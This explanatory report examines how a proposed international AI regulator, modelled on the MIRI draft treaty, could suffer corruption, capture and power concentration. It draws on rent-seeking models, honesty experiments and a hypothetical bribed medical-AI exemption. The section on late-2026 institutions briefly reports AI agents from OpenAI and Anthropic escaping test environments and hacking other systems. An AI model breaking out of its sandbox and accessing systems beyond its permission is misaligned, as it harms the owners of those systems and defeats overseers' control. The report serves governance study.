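# Corruption, capture and the concentration of power in a central international AI regulator

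## What a central AI regulator would be, and what powers it would hold

A central international AI regulator is a proposed body above national governments with binding authority over the most advanced AI. Depending on the proposal, its officials could license the training of new models, inspect data centres, grant exemptions from a general ban, order a shutdown, or build the most capable systems themselves while the law bars everyone else from doing so. No such body existed in December 2026. Its supporters mostly fear that AI could escape human control or help someone kill on a mass scale, and they would give the regulator correspondingly strong powers. Those powers would be so valuable to companies, governments and the officials who held them that corruption and capture, already familiar problems in ordinary regulation, would be unusually serious here.

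Authority over AI is already divided into layers, together called a governance stack. Companies' own rules, such as a promise not to release a model that fails certain safety tests, form the bottom layer. The next layers are national regulators and, in the European Union, a regional regulator. The top layer is international and has only forums, standards and scientific panels, which can guide governments but not bind them. A central regulator would add to this layer a body that could make binding decisions.

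The argument for a central regulator starts from competition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a deal between the two countries without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. A cautious government therefore gains little by restraining its own companies, and it has no way of its own to inspect a rival's data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives a practical reason to think a global authority could do better. Advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, and only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in the supply chain, compared with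 six to 59 manufacturers for each item under the main nuclear export controls. Better algorithms also keep cutting the computation needed for a given capability, about threefold a year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. A treaty with fixed numbers would soon be out of date, so someone would need standing authority to change the rules. Much of the corruption risk comes from that authority, because an official who can change a limit can take bribes to do so.

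### Three designs

The mildest design is an inspecting and licensing agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In Belfield's version, national regulators would do most of the regulating. Companies would first notify their government before a very large training run, later submit a structured argument that the run is safe, and eventually wait for approval. An International AI Agency would harmonise these national regimes, monitor whether they met its standards, and promote research and shared access. It would have leverage because a companion treaty would bar states without a certified regime from importing state-of-the-art chips. The agency's most valuable decision would be whether to certify a state's regime. In a stronger variant, the agency would license companies directly.

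A central regulator could instead enforce a halt. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to stop progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would refuse most requests to train large models, so permission would be scarce.

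The most concentrated design makes the international body the only lawful developer of advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed this in 2023 as the Multinational AGI Consortium, with a moratorium on advanced development by anyone else. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work.) Belfield's plan for a partnership between the US government, its allies and companies is fairly similar because it would gradually absorb the remaining projects, but one country would lead it. In either case, the people in charge would hold the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system and allow whoever has them to run it. This would give them much more power than inspectors, who don't need to own the systems they inspect.

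One design can also turn into another. Scher and colleagues list several possible conditions for lifting their proposed halt, including the creation of a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. A body that began by enforcing the halt could end up supervising or running the only project, so its founders would have to plan for later officials having much more power than the first ones.

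### The powers in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues wrote their proposal as a treaty, article by article, which makes it the most useful text for seeing who would decide what. They call many of its numbers guesses, and nobody has adopted it. The treaty would create an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, to set policy and appoint a Director-General. The Director-General would run the Coalition Technical Body, which would make the daily decisions, subject to a veto by any Council member.

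**Compute thresholds.** The treaty limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use, measured in FLOP. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP (the Strict Threshold) is illegal. Developers need permission to train between 10²² FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10²⁴ FLOP, and must accept monitoring. Anyone may train freely below 10²² FLOP. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the treaty.

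These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach the Monitored Threshold and two years to reach the Strict Threshold. By the same arithmetic, about 390 chips costing around $12 million would reach the Strict Threshold in a month. Many companies could afford that but the treaty would forbid them from going further, so permission to exceed the limit would be worth roughly as much as a near-monopoly on new, larger models.

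The Director-General proposes changes to the thresholds. For a training run between the two limits, on-site inspectors from the United States and China must both approve in writing before training starts, and either can refuse or demand modifications. Staff of the Technical Body can separately deny a run if the developer gives them too little access to its data. Approval allows a company to train a medium-sized model, and quick approval lets it train before its competitors.

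**The list of permitted techniques.** Any run above the Monitored Threshold may use only methods on a whitelist that the Technical Body maintains. These methods include model architectures, ways of preparing data, and the algorithms that adjust the weights. A company that has spent years researching a proprietary method can lawfully use it at scale only if it is listed. Keeping the method off the list would be worth almost as much to the company's rivals as a listing would be to the company. Experts could reasonably disagree about many entries, so a decision that had been bought would be hard to tell from an honest one.

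**Pause orders.** If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the Technical Body can pause a single run or a whole class of runs until it judges that they can safely proceed. The article contains no definition of "worrisome" and no time limit. The power is meant to be used quickly, since a dangerous model could be finished before a committee agreed on criteria. But a pause order leaves a developer with idle chips and a badly disrupted schedule. The developer would pay to have the order lifted, and a competitor might pay to have it extended for another month.

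The Technical Body may authorise exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General deems safe. An exemption can permit supervised training above the Strict Threshold, or create a presumption of approval for training between the two thresholds. Exemptions are probably the most valuable thing the regulator could give a company, and they are also where officials have the most room to decide cases without a fixed rule. The article sets no criteria for what counts as safe and does not require the Director-General to publish reasons. The boundaries between categories are also unclear. A large model trained on medical text may turn out to be good at many other things, so applicants have a strong incentive to describe a general system as a specialised one, and the official has to decide before anyone can test the resulting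 model.

**Emergency changes.** Where inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can act alone and immediately to change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that counts as regulated, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. This power would most naturally be used to tighten a limit after a surprise discovery, but the wording also allows the Director-General to loosen one, and nothing prevents a similar change from being issued when the first expires. Within thirty days, the 390 chips above could complete a run at the Strict Threshold, and the trained model would still exist after the emergency rule ended. Advance notice of a change would also be valuable to a developer hurrying to finish a run and to anyone trading shares in chip companies.

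**Access to code, data and models.** Before a monitored run, the developer must report all of its training code and data, along with an estimate of the computation. Technical Body staff get supervised access with logging, and inspectors may not carry data or storage devices out of the facility. The Technical Body can also request checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, up to and including the finished model. A developer would want the lightest form of access possible, because these are its main trade secrets. The harm from a bad decision would mostly be theft. Article XIII, which keeps member states away from models they did not train unless the owner agrees, is also in tension with Article X, which requires the Technical Body to pass all the information it receives to the United States and China without filtering. A great deal of money, and possibly a military advantage,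 could depend on whether a checkpoint counts as information.

Several further powers concern hardware, research and inspections.

| Power | Who decides | What a favourable decision is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Approving transfers of AI chips, on 14 days' notice | Technical Body, presuming approval between member states | New computing capacity, on schedule |
| Approving transfers of chip-making equipment | Executive Council | Years of domestic chip production |
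| Capping yearly chip production | Executive Council | For a manufacturer, a large share of a restricted market |
| Switching off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify | Technical Body | A data centre that keeps earning |
| Classing restricted research as controlled or prohibited | Technical Body's research division | A research programme that stays legal |
| Inspecting a suspected site, at most 20 times a year per country | Executive Council | For the accused state, secrecy; for the accuser, a look inside |

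The Technical Body would have no soldiers and would rely on member states for enforcement, but its decisions would affect who could be attacked. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without its authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Article XII allows member states, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb projects with that aim. Authorisation would therefore give a company the right to train and, unlike a drug or banking licence, some protection against attack.

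### Corruption, capture and related terms

Corruption is the use of an official position for private gain, which can be power as well as money. An adviser to the Director-General would clearly be corrupt if he pushed through a medical exemption for a company that had promised him a job.

Capture is broader than corruption, because an institution can come to serve a company, a state or a faction instead of the purpose its founders gave it without anyone breaking a law. Suppose the Technical Body hires most of its experts from two large AI companies. The experts approve the techniques they know and reject unfamiliar ones, which they sincerely believe are risky. After a few years only those two companies can train anything new, and rules against bribery would not have prevented it.

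Internal capture is a takeover by or through the institution's own leaders or staff. For example, Article III of the MIRI draft lets the Director-General create and disband the Technical Body's divisions, including the one that handles legal affairs and compliance. A Director-General who disliked a legal opinion could abolish the division that wrote it, at least until a Council member objected.

Such problems can go unnoticed because the Technical Body often knows more about its work than the member states that delegate it. This is a principal-agent problem, with the states as principals and the Technical Body as their agent. When its staff report that a model showed worrisome behaviour, a government that has never examined the model can do little except believe them. The gap in knowledge would be narrower for the United States and China, which receive everything and run their own verification,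 than for the other members.

Any of these could lead to power concentration, in which a small group gains authority that others can no longer check or reverse. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some pathways to authoritarian abuse, but argue that the current course is worse, because if a private company built a controllable superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. If their forecast is right, that is a strong reason to prefer the treaty to no treaty. It does not help much in deciding how to guard the treaty against abuse, for which they offer only a short list of possible safeguards: multilateral control, narrowly defined authority and transparency.

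### International AI institutions in late 2026

Interest in global rules rose sharply in 2026. At the UN General Assembly that September, 128 of 194 national statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Some of the pressure came from the industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details.

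On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for licensing of the most advanced systems. The company heads asked for less. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards and fast incident reporting, while Amodei proposed narrow agreements, such as one against using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that would let states assess the capabilities of advanced models (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). *Heads of AI firms tell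 UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that both men also warned against letting one company or country concentrate the power of AI. A strong regulator could help prevent that, but a company or country could also use the regulator to gain such power.

Governments disagreed about global AI governance. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reported that France's foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN and build a global mechanism for AI governance, while Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide its own controls. The clearest opponent was the United States, whose representative, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, he rejected all efforts by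 international bodies to assert "centralized control". The MIRI draft gives the United States one of two founding seats, so a treaty of that kind cannot start unless the United States reverses its position.

The arrangements governments had set up were much weaker, and no global body could order a halt to a training run. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs, to assess evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to give states a place to talk. China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents.

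The main new instrument within the United States was the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

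The European Commission came closest to holding binding power above the national level. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026).

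## Who would seek the top posts, and how holding power changes conduct

Anyone designing a regulator with the powers in the MIRI draft has to ask who would want to run it. In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes about the long-term effects of AI, worried about a closely related case, in which a single project reaches AGI first and gains enormous power over everyone else. His argument therefore applies most directly to an international body that builds advanced AI itself, and less to one that only inspects data centres. The title refers to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which wise and powerful characters turn down because they fear what it would do to them.

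Cotton-Barratt thinks that an organisation with great power, or good prospects of getting it, may attract people who want power and will try to take control. He also thinks that power changes the people who hold it. Most people, he argues, have roughly as much power as those around them and depend on them, which steers them toward behaviour that others can accept. Someone who no longer needs anyone's cooperation is no longer steered in this way.

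He calls the essay deliberately one-sided, and says he developed his account of the mechanism by thinking it through and questioning language models about the main theories. So it is best read as two hypotheses, one about selection (who applies and wins) and one about the effect of office (how the job changes whoever gets it). They are easy to confuse, because an official who takes bribes may have arrived corrupt or become so later. Designers need to know which happened, because better screening of candidates helps against bad selection but does little if the office corrupts people who were honest when they took it.

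### What rivals would spend on a post

The economist Gordon Tullock, in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), modelled competition for a prize that some authority hands out. It works like a lottery in which money buys tickets: each rival's chance of winning equals that rival's share of everyone's spending. If the prize is worth V, rival *i* spends xᵢ and all the rivals together spend X, then rival *i* can expect to gain

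V · xᵢ/X − xᵢ.

Each extra dollar raises the rival's chance by a little less than the one before. A sensible rival stops when the last dollar adds exactly one dollar of expected winnings, which happens when V(X − xᵢ)/X² = 1. With n identical rivals, X is n times what each one spends, so each spends (n − 1)V/n².

Suppose four rivals compete for a post worth $10 billion. Each would spend $1.875 billion, for a total of $7.5 billion. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning, worth $2.5 billion, so each expects a profit of only $625 million. Two rivals would spend $5 billion in total and ten would spend $9 billion, so the total approaches the full value of the prize as more rivals join. The $10 billion figure is illustrative, but a post whose holder decides which companies may train larger models could easily be worth that much to one of those companies.

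The model assumes that all the rivals value the post equally, know this about each other, choose their spending at the same time, don't mind risk, have no budget limit and get nothing back if they lose. Real contests break most of these assumptions. The model's most important assumption is probably that spending buys chances at a fixed rate. Tullock also considered versions in which the decision responds less to spending, and the rivals then spend proportionally less. If a careful appointments committee made the decision only a fifth as responsive, the four rivals would spend $1.5 billion in all. Some of the spending also isn't wasted, because aid that a government promises in return for a vote still reaches the voting country.

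In the model, when two rivals value a post differently, each spends in proportion to what the post is worth to them, and their chances of winning follow the same proportion. Suppose an honest candidate values a job at $1 million for its salary and prestige, while a dishonest one expects to make another $3 million from bribes. The dishonest candidate then wins four times out of five, despite being no more talented.

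But someone who sincerely believes that the world's survival depends on running the regulator properly might want the post even more than the bribe-taker does, and wanting it badly helps a candidate win it, whatever the reason. Sincerity isn't entirely reassuring, though, since Cotton-Barratt also worries about well-intentioned people who do atrocious things and tell themselves that this is the safer course.

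### Why governments would compete too

Very few people could spend $1.875 billion seeking a post, but governments and large companies could. They may also have more reason to, because a friendly Director-General could be worth far more to them than the salary is to the Director-General. The main contestants would therefore be backers, each with a candidate. They would spend money and diplomats' time, promise aid, and support other countries' candidates for posts elsewhere. A backer may get what it wants because the winner already shares its views, even if it applies no pressure later.

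The United Nations provides some evidence that countries compete like this. In *Who Runs the International System?* (2019), Paul Novosad and Eric Werker recorded the nationality of the people in roughly 80 of the most senior posts in the UN Secretariat each year from 1947 to 2007. Relative to their share of world population, Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland were the most overrepresented. The United States was also overrepresented, and China was heavily underrepresented.

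The UN Charter requires hiring for competence and integrity, so Novosad and Werker allowed for the size of each country's college-educated population and its freedom from corruption. Even then, investment in diplomacy was the most robust predictor of senior posts. Wealth per person, economic output, military spending, foreign aid and democracy were also associated with more posts, but less strongly. The diplomacy finding is consistent with effort improving a country's chances, but doesn't prove it, because a country with a large diplomatic service also has more experienced diplomats, some of whom would be excellent candidates anyway.

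Early advantages in senior UN appointments seem to have lasted for decades, whereas Tullock's lottery starts afresh each time. Between 1965 and 2005, Western Europe and its offshoots, such as the United States and Australia, fell from 18% to 13% of world population, while their share of senior posts rose from 41% to 45%. If the same happened in an AI regulator, a post won in the first round of appointments would be worth much more than one term in office, and governments would fight harder for it.

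Some UN posts are hardly contested. The five permanent members of the Security Council make up less than 3% of the UN's membership but received more than 20% of senior nominations between 1995 and 2022, according to IPI Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024). France has historically held the peacekeeping department, the United States the political affairs department, Russia the counter-terrorism office and Britain the humanitarian office. A state that holds a post this way doesn't need to outspend rivals for it, and has little reason to nominate its best person, since the alternative is another of its own nationals.

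The head of the organisation can still improve the choice. Devex's *The UN's big power job monopoly* describes how Secretary-General António Guterres passed over Britain's official nominees for the humanitarian post and picked Martin Griffiths, a Briton with long experience of humanitarian operations.

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would initially choose the Director-General. If both had to agree, neither could secure its preferred candidate by outspending the other. They might settle on someone weak whom neither feared, or divide the senior jobs between them, as the permanent members have done at the UN. Tullock's model would then describe the competition for the remaining posts better than the competition for the top one.

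### How a few bad applicants become a larger problem

The few people who would abuse a post can make up a noticeable share of the applicants if they are keener than others to apply. Suppose 1,000 people are qualified to run the regulator and 20 of them, or 2%, would abuse the post. If half of those 20 apply but only a tenth of the other 980 do, the pool contains 10 would-be abusers and 98 others. The would-be abusers' share has then risen from 2% to about 9%.

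If a screening process then rejects 80% of the abusers and 10% of the others, two abusers and about 88 others remain, which brings the abusers' share back to about 2%. So a fairly good screen only undoes the damage from self-selection. It also rejects slightly more good candidates (ten) than bad ones (eight), and the good candidates it rejects may complain, with some justification, that the process is unfair.

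These numbers are invented. Readers can check how much the result depends on them by varying how likely abusers are to apply relative to everyone else, while keeping the 2% and the screen the same. For example, abusers would be twenty times as likely to apply if all of them applied and only one in twenty of the others did.

| How likely abusers are to apply, compared with others | Abusers among applicants | Abusers after screening | Chance that at least one of ten appointees is an abuser |
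|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds as likely | 1.3% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Equally likely | 2% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Five times as likely | 9% | 2% | 20% |
| Twenty times as likely | 29% | 8% | 58% |

The last column matters because the regulator would need more than one good appointment. Ten appointees could be ten senior officials serving together or ten Directors-General serving five years each. A halt lasting decades would need many successors. The column is based on independent, random draws from the people who pass the screen. If one government picked several of the officials for their loyalty, bad appointments would come in clusters.

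An 80% rejection rate is also optimistic, because people planning to abuse a post have a strong reason to prepare for the screening, and some will be very good at it. If the screening caught only 30% of them, they would still be about 7% of the remaining candidates. Competition among those candidates could then raise the abusers' share again, if they valued the post more than the others did and campaigned harder.

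### Do dishonest people want to work for the state?

Two studies have measured something close to the application ratio in this example, with opposite results. *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) found that students in India who cheated on a simple task were more likely to want public-sector jobs. *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) found that in Denmark, the more honest students preferred public service.

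In the Indian experiment, 669 final-year students from seven universities in Bangalore each rolled a die 42 times in private and wrote down the results. They earned half a rupee for a one, rising to three rupees for a six. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but a long run of fives and sixes is very unlikely to be luck. About 34% of the students reported totals that an honest person would reach roughly one time in a hundred. Students with above-median totals were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job, though that estimate is only marginally significant. The statistical evidence is much stronger when the students' full range of totals is used, with each standard deviation increase linked to a 4.2-point rise.

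To check whether cheating at dice predicts corruption at work, Hanna and Wang gave the task to 165 government nurses whose attendance other researchers had recorded through surprise visits over two years. Nurses with above-median dice scores were roughly 7 percentage points more likely to be absent on days for which they were drawing pay. Answers to direct questions about bribery and getting ahead predicted neither the nurses' absences nor their dice scores, which suggests that an ethics questionnaire would be a poor way to screen candidates. Tests of ability were no help either, since clever students cheated about as much as the others.

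The Danish experiment used 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. Each thought of a number, watched a die roll on a screen and then reported what the guess had been, 40 times over, earning about 33 US cents for every correct guess. Honest guessing produces between six and seven hits. Barfort and colleagues turned the number of hits into an estimated cheat rate,

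6/5 × (hits/40 − 1/6),

which is zero for someone who does no better than chance and one for someone who claims to have guessed right every time. Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated 36% of the time, and the rest cheated 46% of the time. By the end of 2017, 155 of the students had started work. The gap in cheating between those who had actually entered public service and those who hadn't was about the same size, though the group was too small for the result to be statistically significant.

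A simple model in Hanna and Wang's paper shows how the two results could both be right. In the model, people apply for a government job if the salary, the satisfaction of serving the public and whatever they can make from corruption add up to more than a private employer would pay. In Denmark corruption is rare and private firms pay better, so students who care most about money tend to choose finance, and these students also cheat more. The Danish team asked what would happen at different salaries and found that the honesty gap shrank as public pay rose. The gap reversed once the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner (about $1,700) a month more than the private one. The team could not test whether students' beliefs about corruption also mattered.

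On this reasoning, different jobs within one regulator could attract different people. An inspector would probably earn much less than an engineer at an AI company and have few chances to profit from corruption, so the job might appeal mainly to people who believe in the work, as in Denmark. The official who grants exemptions might earn the same modest salary, but the chance of bribes, favours and later jobs would make the post more attractive to anyone willing to accept them. Raising all salaries, a common remedy for corruption, could make the pool of applicants worse even if it made bribes less tempting to existing staff.

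Both studies found differences far smaller than the fivefold one in the invented example. In Denmark, around 35% of the students who cheated at least half the time wanted a public-service career, compared with 53% of those who almost never cheated, so the dishonest students were about two thirds as likely to want one. In India, the 6.3-point gap would be a fivefold difference only if fewer than 2% of the more honest students wanted government work, which is hard to believe because the researchers recruited students from courses that lead to it. Barfort and colleagues also mention another Indian study, which found more dishonesty at a university that prepares students for public service, and an Indonesian one that found no relationship between bribery in a game and career plans. Across these studies, dishonest people don't seem to be consistently drawn to government work.

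But none of these researchers studied people competing for a senior international post. Their subjects were students thinking about a first job and nurses at rural clinics, and the stakes were a few dollars or some sweets. A plausible Director-General would have decades of experience and a government's backing. A career that long might filter out dishonest people, or only those who cheat clumsily. Hanna and Wang's results for nurses give a small hint of how hard it would be to tell which had happened. Nurses with more years in government had higher dice scores, while those who had stayed longer at the same clinic had lower ones. Perhaps dishonest staff are better at getting moved to good postings, or perhaps clinics keep honest staff for longer.

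### Psychopathic traits and leadership

Cotton-Barratt is more concerned about people who crave power than about petty cheating. Psychologists have studied a related group, people with psychopathic traits, who tend to be bold, impulsive and lacking in empathy without meeting any clinical definition. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined 92 samples and found that people with these traits were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. The study was testing claims like those in newspapers that one chief executive in five is a psychopath. Credé said there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill executive suites (Iowa State University, 2018).

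The result depends on how researchers decide who counts as a leader. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* notes that Landay and her co-authors found the link when they counted the leadership positions people had held, but not when they used colleagues' ratings of who led informally. Such people may be better at impressing those who appoint them than those who work with them every day. If so, a government or council that chooses a Director-General after a few interviews would do well to consult the candidates' former subordinates too.

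Other studies also give little support to the idea that ruthless people generally rise to the top. *Predicting Leader Emergence with Bright and Dark Traits* (2019) found that leaders were less Machiavellian and more agreeable than non-leaders, and that only extraversion, openness and dominance predicted who led after adjusting for overlap between traits. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, an internet survey of 3,388 people that focused on leadership, found mostly small associations with psychopathic traits. However, in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, Hedrih (2026) describes a newer meta-analysis in which people with stronger psychopathic traits did their jobs less well and behaved more often in ways that harmed their employers.

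A weak tendency can still matter for posts that people reach only after many promotions. If people with some trait were 20% more likely than others to win each of five successive promotions, they would be about two and a half times as likely to reach the top (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5). Nobody has shown that this happens in international organisations, and poor performance could just as well hold such people back.

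Screening out everyone with these traits might also be a mistake. Landay and Harms found signs that a moderate level of them could help a leader, since boldness makes it easier to take difficult decisions when others are afraid. A Director-General would need some boldness to order a powerful company to stop a training run.

### What power does to people who get it

Researchers can separate the effect of holding office from the effect of who gets it by handing out power at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this in two experiments with real money, reported in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). In the first, they randomly made 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school leaders. Each leader decided once how to divide money with followers, who had no say. The standard division gave the leader 220 points and a single follower 190. A selfish option gave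 the leader 50 more points but took 60 in total from the followers, leaving the group worse off overall.

Bendahan and colleagues varied power in two ways. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some also had a fourth, more selfish option, which gave the leader 150 extra points and made the followers lose 180. The table gives the estimated probability that a leader chose a selfish option.

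| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

Doubling the rate of selfish choices is a large effect, but it may be weaker evidence that power changes people than it seems. With three followers, each lost only 20 points where a lone follower would have lost 60, so the leader did less harm to any one person. The fourth option also offered three times as much money. Perhaps the leaders' consciences had not changed, and selfishness had just become more profitable and easier to excuse. That would still be worrying in a regulator, where one exemption could be worth a fortune and expose everyone to a small extra risk.

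The second experiment, with 168 leaders, was harder to explain as plain selfishness, because the students first said what a responsible leader ought to do. Only about 3% named the selfish option, and Bendahan and colleagues told everyone the result. The leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages. All of them began with one follower and three options. In the second stage, 72 of them got two more followers, and in the third, those 72 also got the very selfish option. The other 96 had one follower and three options throughout.

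Most leaders who gained power broke the standard they had set themselves. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 19% of those who gained power never used it in the last two stages, compared with 47% of those whose power stayed the same. The estimated chance that a leader who gained power would be selfish in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when they got extra followers, and then to 39% when they got the extra option. For leaders whose power stayed the same, it remained between 13% and 15%. Most of the increase came when the largest payoff became available, which again suggests that temptation caused much of the change.

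Bendahan and colleagues had measured the leaders' honesty with a personality questionnaire weeks before the experiment. Honest leaders made fewer selfish choices at the start, but gaining power affected them about as much as it affected the others. The experiment had so few leaders that it could have missed a modest protective effect of honesty. Still, it doesn't support the hope that a regulator could screen for honest people and then stop worrying about their conduct.

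Power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone. Mead (2018) then studied narcissism, especially entitlement and willingness to exploit others. Both were higher in people with higher testosterone, according to *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018). This is of little use in choosing officials, since no government is likely to accept a hormone test for a Director-General.

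The experiments don't test Cotton-Barratt's explanation, that power cuts people off from social pressure. Every leader was anonymous and no follower could answer back, so even the least powerful leaders were already free of that pressure. A real Director-General would have hostile governments, journalists and ambitious deputies watching. How much pressure reached the office would depend a good deal on secrecy, because an exemption granted without published reasons, as the MIRI draft allows, is unlikely to embarrass anyone.

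An official can also become more insulated over time. 80,000 Hours warns in *Extreme power concentration* that power-seeking people in authority might remove safeguards others had put in place once they became inconvenient. A Director-General who had already disbanded the legal division would hear fewer objections to the next step.

Even if holding office corrupts only a few people, this could outweigh the effects of selection. In the invented example, about 2% of candidates were would-be abusers after screening. If holding the post then led one in twenty of the others to abuse it before their term ended, the share of abusers would rise to about 7%. More than two thirds of them would be people who were sincere when they said they would never abuse the post.

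## How insiders could sell or misuse the regulator's decisions

A corrupt official at the regulator needs something to sell and a way to get paid. Exemptions are the obvious thing to sell, and the MIRI draft is detailed enough to work out how a company might buy one.

### A corrupt exemption from start to finish

Suppose an AI company wants to carry out a training run five times as large as the law allows. The draft lets the Technical Body exempt medical technology, so the company applies to train a medical model. Some of the training data is medical, but more than half is ordinary text and computer code. The company explains, correctly, that a model has to understand language before it can understand medicine, but it could give the same explanation for a model built for any other purpose.

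The application goes to a division head who advises the Director-General on exemptions. Her staff test a small pilot model the company trained the same way and find that it is unusually good at writing software, including software for training other AI systems. That suggests the full model would be a general system with some medical knowledge. She could reasonably recommend refusal, but she could also defend approval with monitoring, because nobody knows for certain how the full model would turn out.

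A few weeks later, one of the company's investors offers her brother a well-paid consultancy. Nobody mentions the application, but she understands what the offer is for, and the investor knows that she does.

She can do this without forging any results. She tells the testers that programming is outside the scope of a medical review, so they move those scores to an annex. She also asks them to repeat the general tests with a shorter time limit, saying doctors need quick answers, and the scores fall. Her summary describes the model as strong in medicine and limited elsewhere. The Director-General, who trusts her, approves the exemption. The United States and China could still veto it, but only if someone on their staff read the annex and realised what it meant.

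Hiding the deal afterwards is fairly easy. The file contains trade secrets, which are a legitimate reason to keep it confidential. If the finished model turns out to be excellent at programming, the division head can blame the tests, since such tests are often imperfect. Even if the regulator then withdrew the exemption, the company would already have its model. The testers are probably the weakest point in the scheme, because they saw the original scores and may wonder why they had to run the tests again.

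### Selling what inspectors learn

An inspector could also make money by selling confidential material, without influencing any decision. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their agreement. Apart from supervised access and the ban on carrying data out of a training facility, the agreement's main protection is a promise that the Technical Body will "maintain robust security practices". How well these measures would work depends on what the thief wants.

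A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, too many for anyone to memorise, but at one byte each, 500 billion would fit on a cheap pocket-sized drive. A thief would have to copy a very large file, which guards could notice or access logs could record. The danger would be greater if the regulator stored companies' model weights at its own offices, because one corrupt system administrator might be able to reach the models of several companies.

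Ideas are much easier to take. The most valuable thing in a company's code might be a mixture of training data, or the discovery that a popular method doesn't work at large scale. An inspector could remember either, leave the regulator a year later and advise an investment fund that owns part of a rival company. The rival's researchers would then start with the right idea. Researchers often arrive at the same idea independently, so the original company might suspect a leak but would struggle to prove it.

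Reports of security flaws are also easy to remember, and they can be valuable to criminals and intelligence agencies. Suppose the regulator's staff test whether a new model can hack, and the model finds an unknown flaw in a common operating system. Anyone who has read the test report could sell the details, though they would lose most of their value once the manufacturer repaired the flaw. The buyer could use them to attack hospitals or banks that have no dealings with the regulator.

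A UN staff regulation, quoted in the UN Dispute Tribunal's *Vanshelboim v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024), already bars officials from using what they learn through their work for private gain, whether their own or that of relatives, friends or anyone else they favour. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule from the start, but enforcing it would be harder, because a secret that an inspector remembers leaves no file for auditors to reopen, as a suspicious exemption would.

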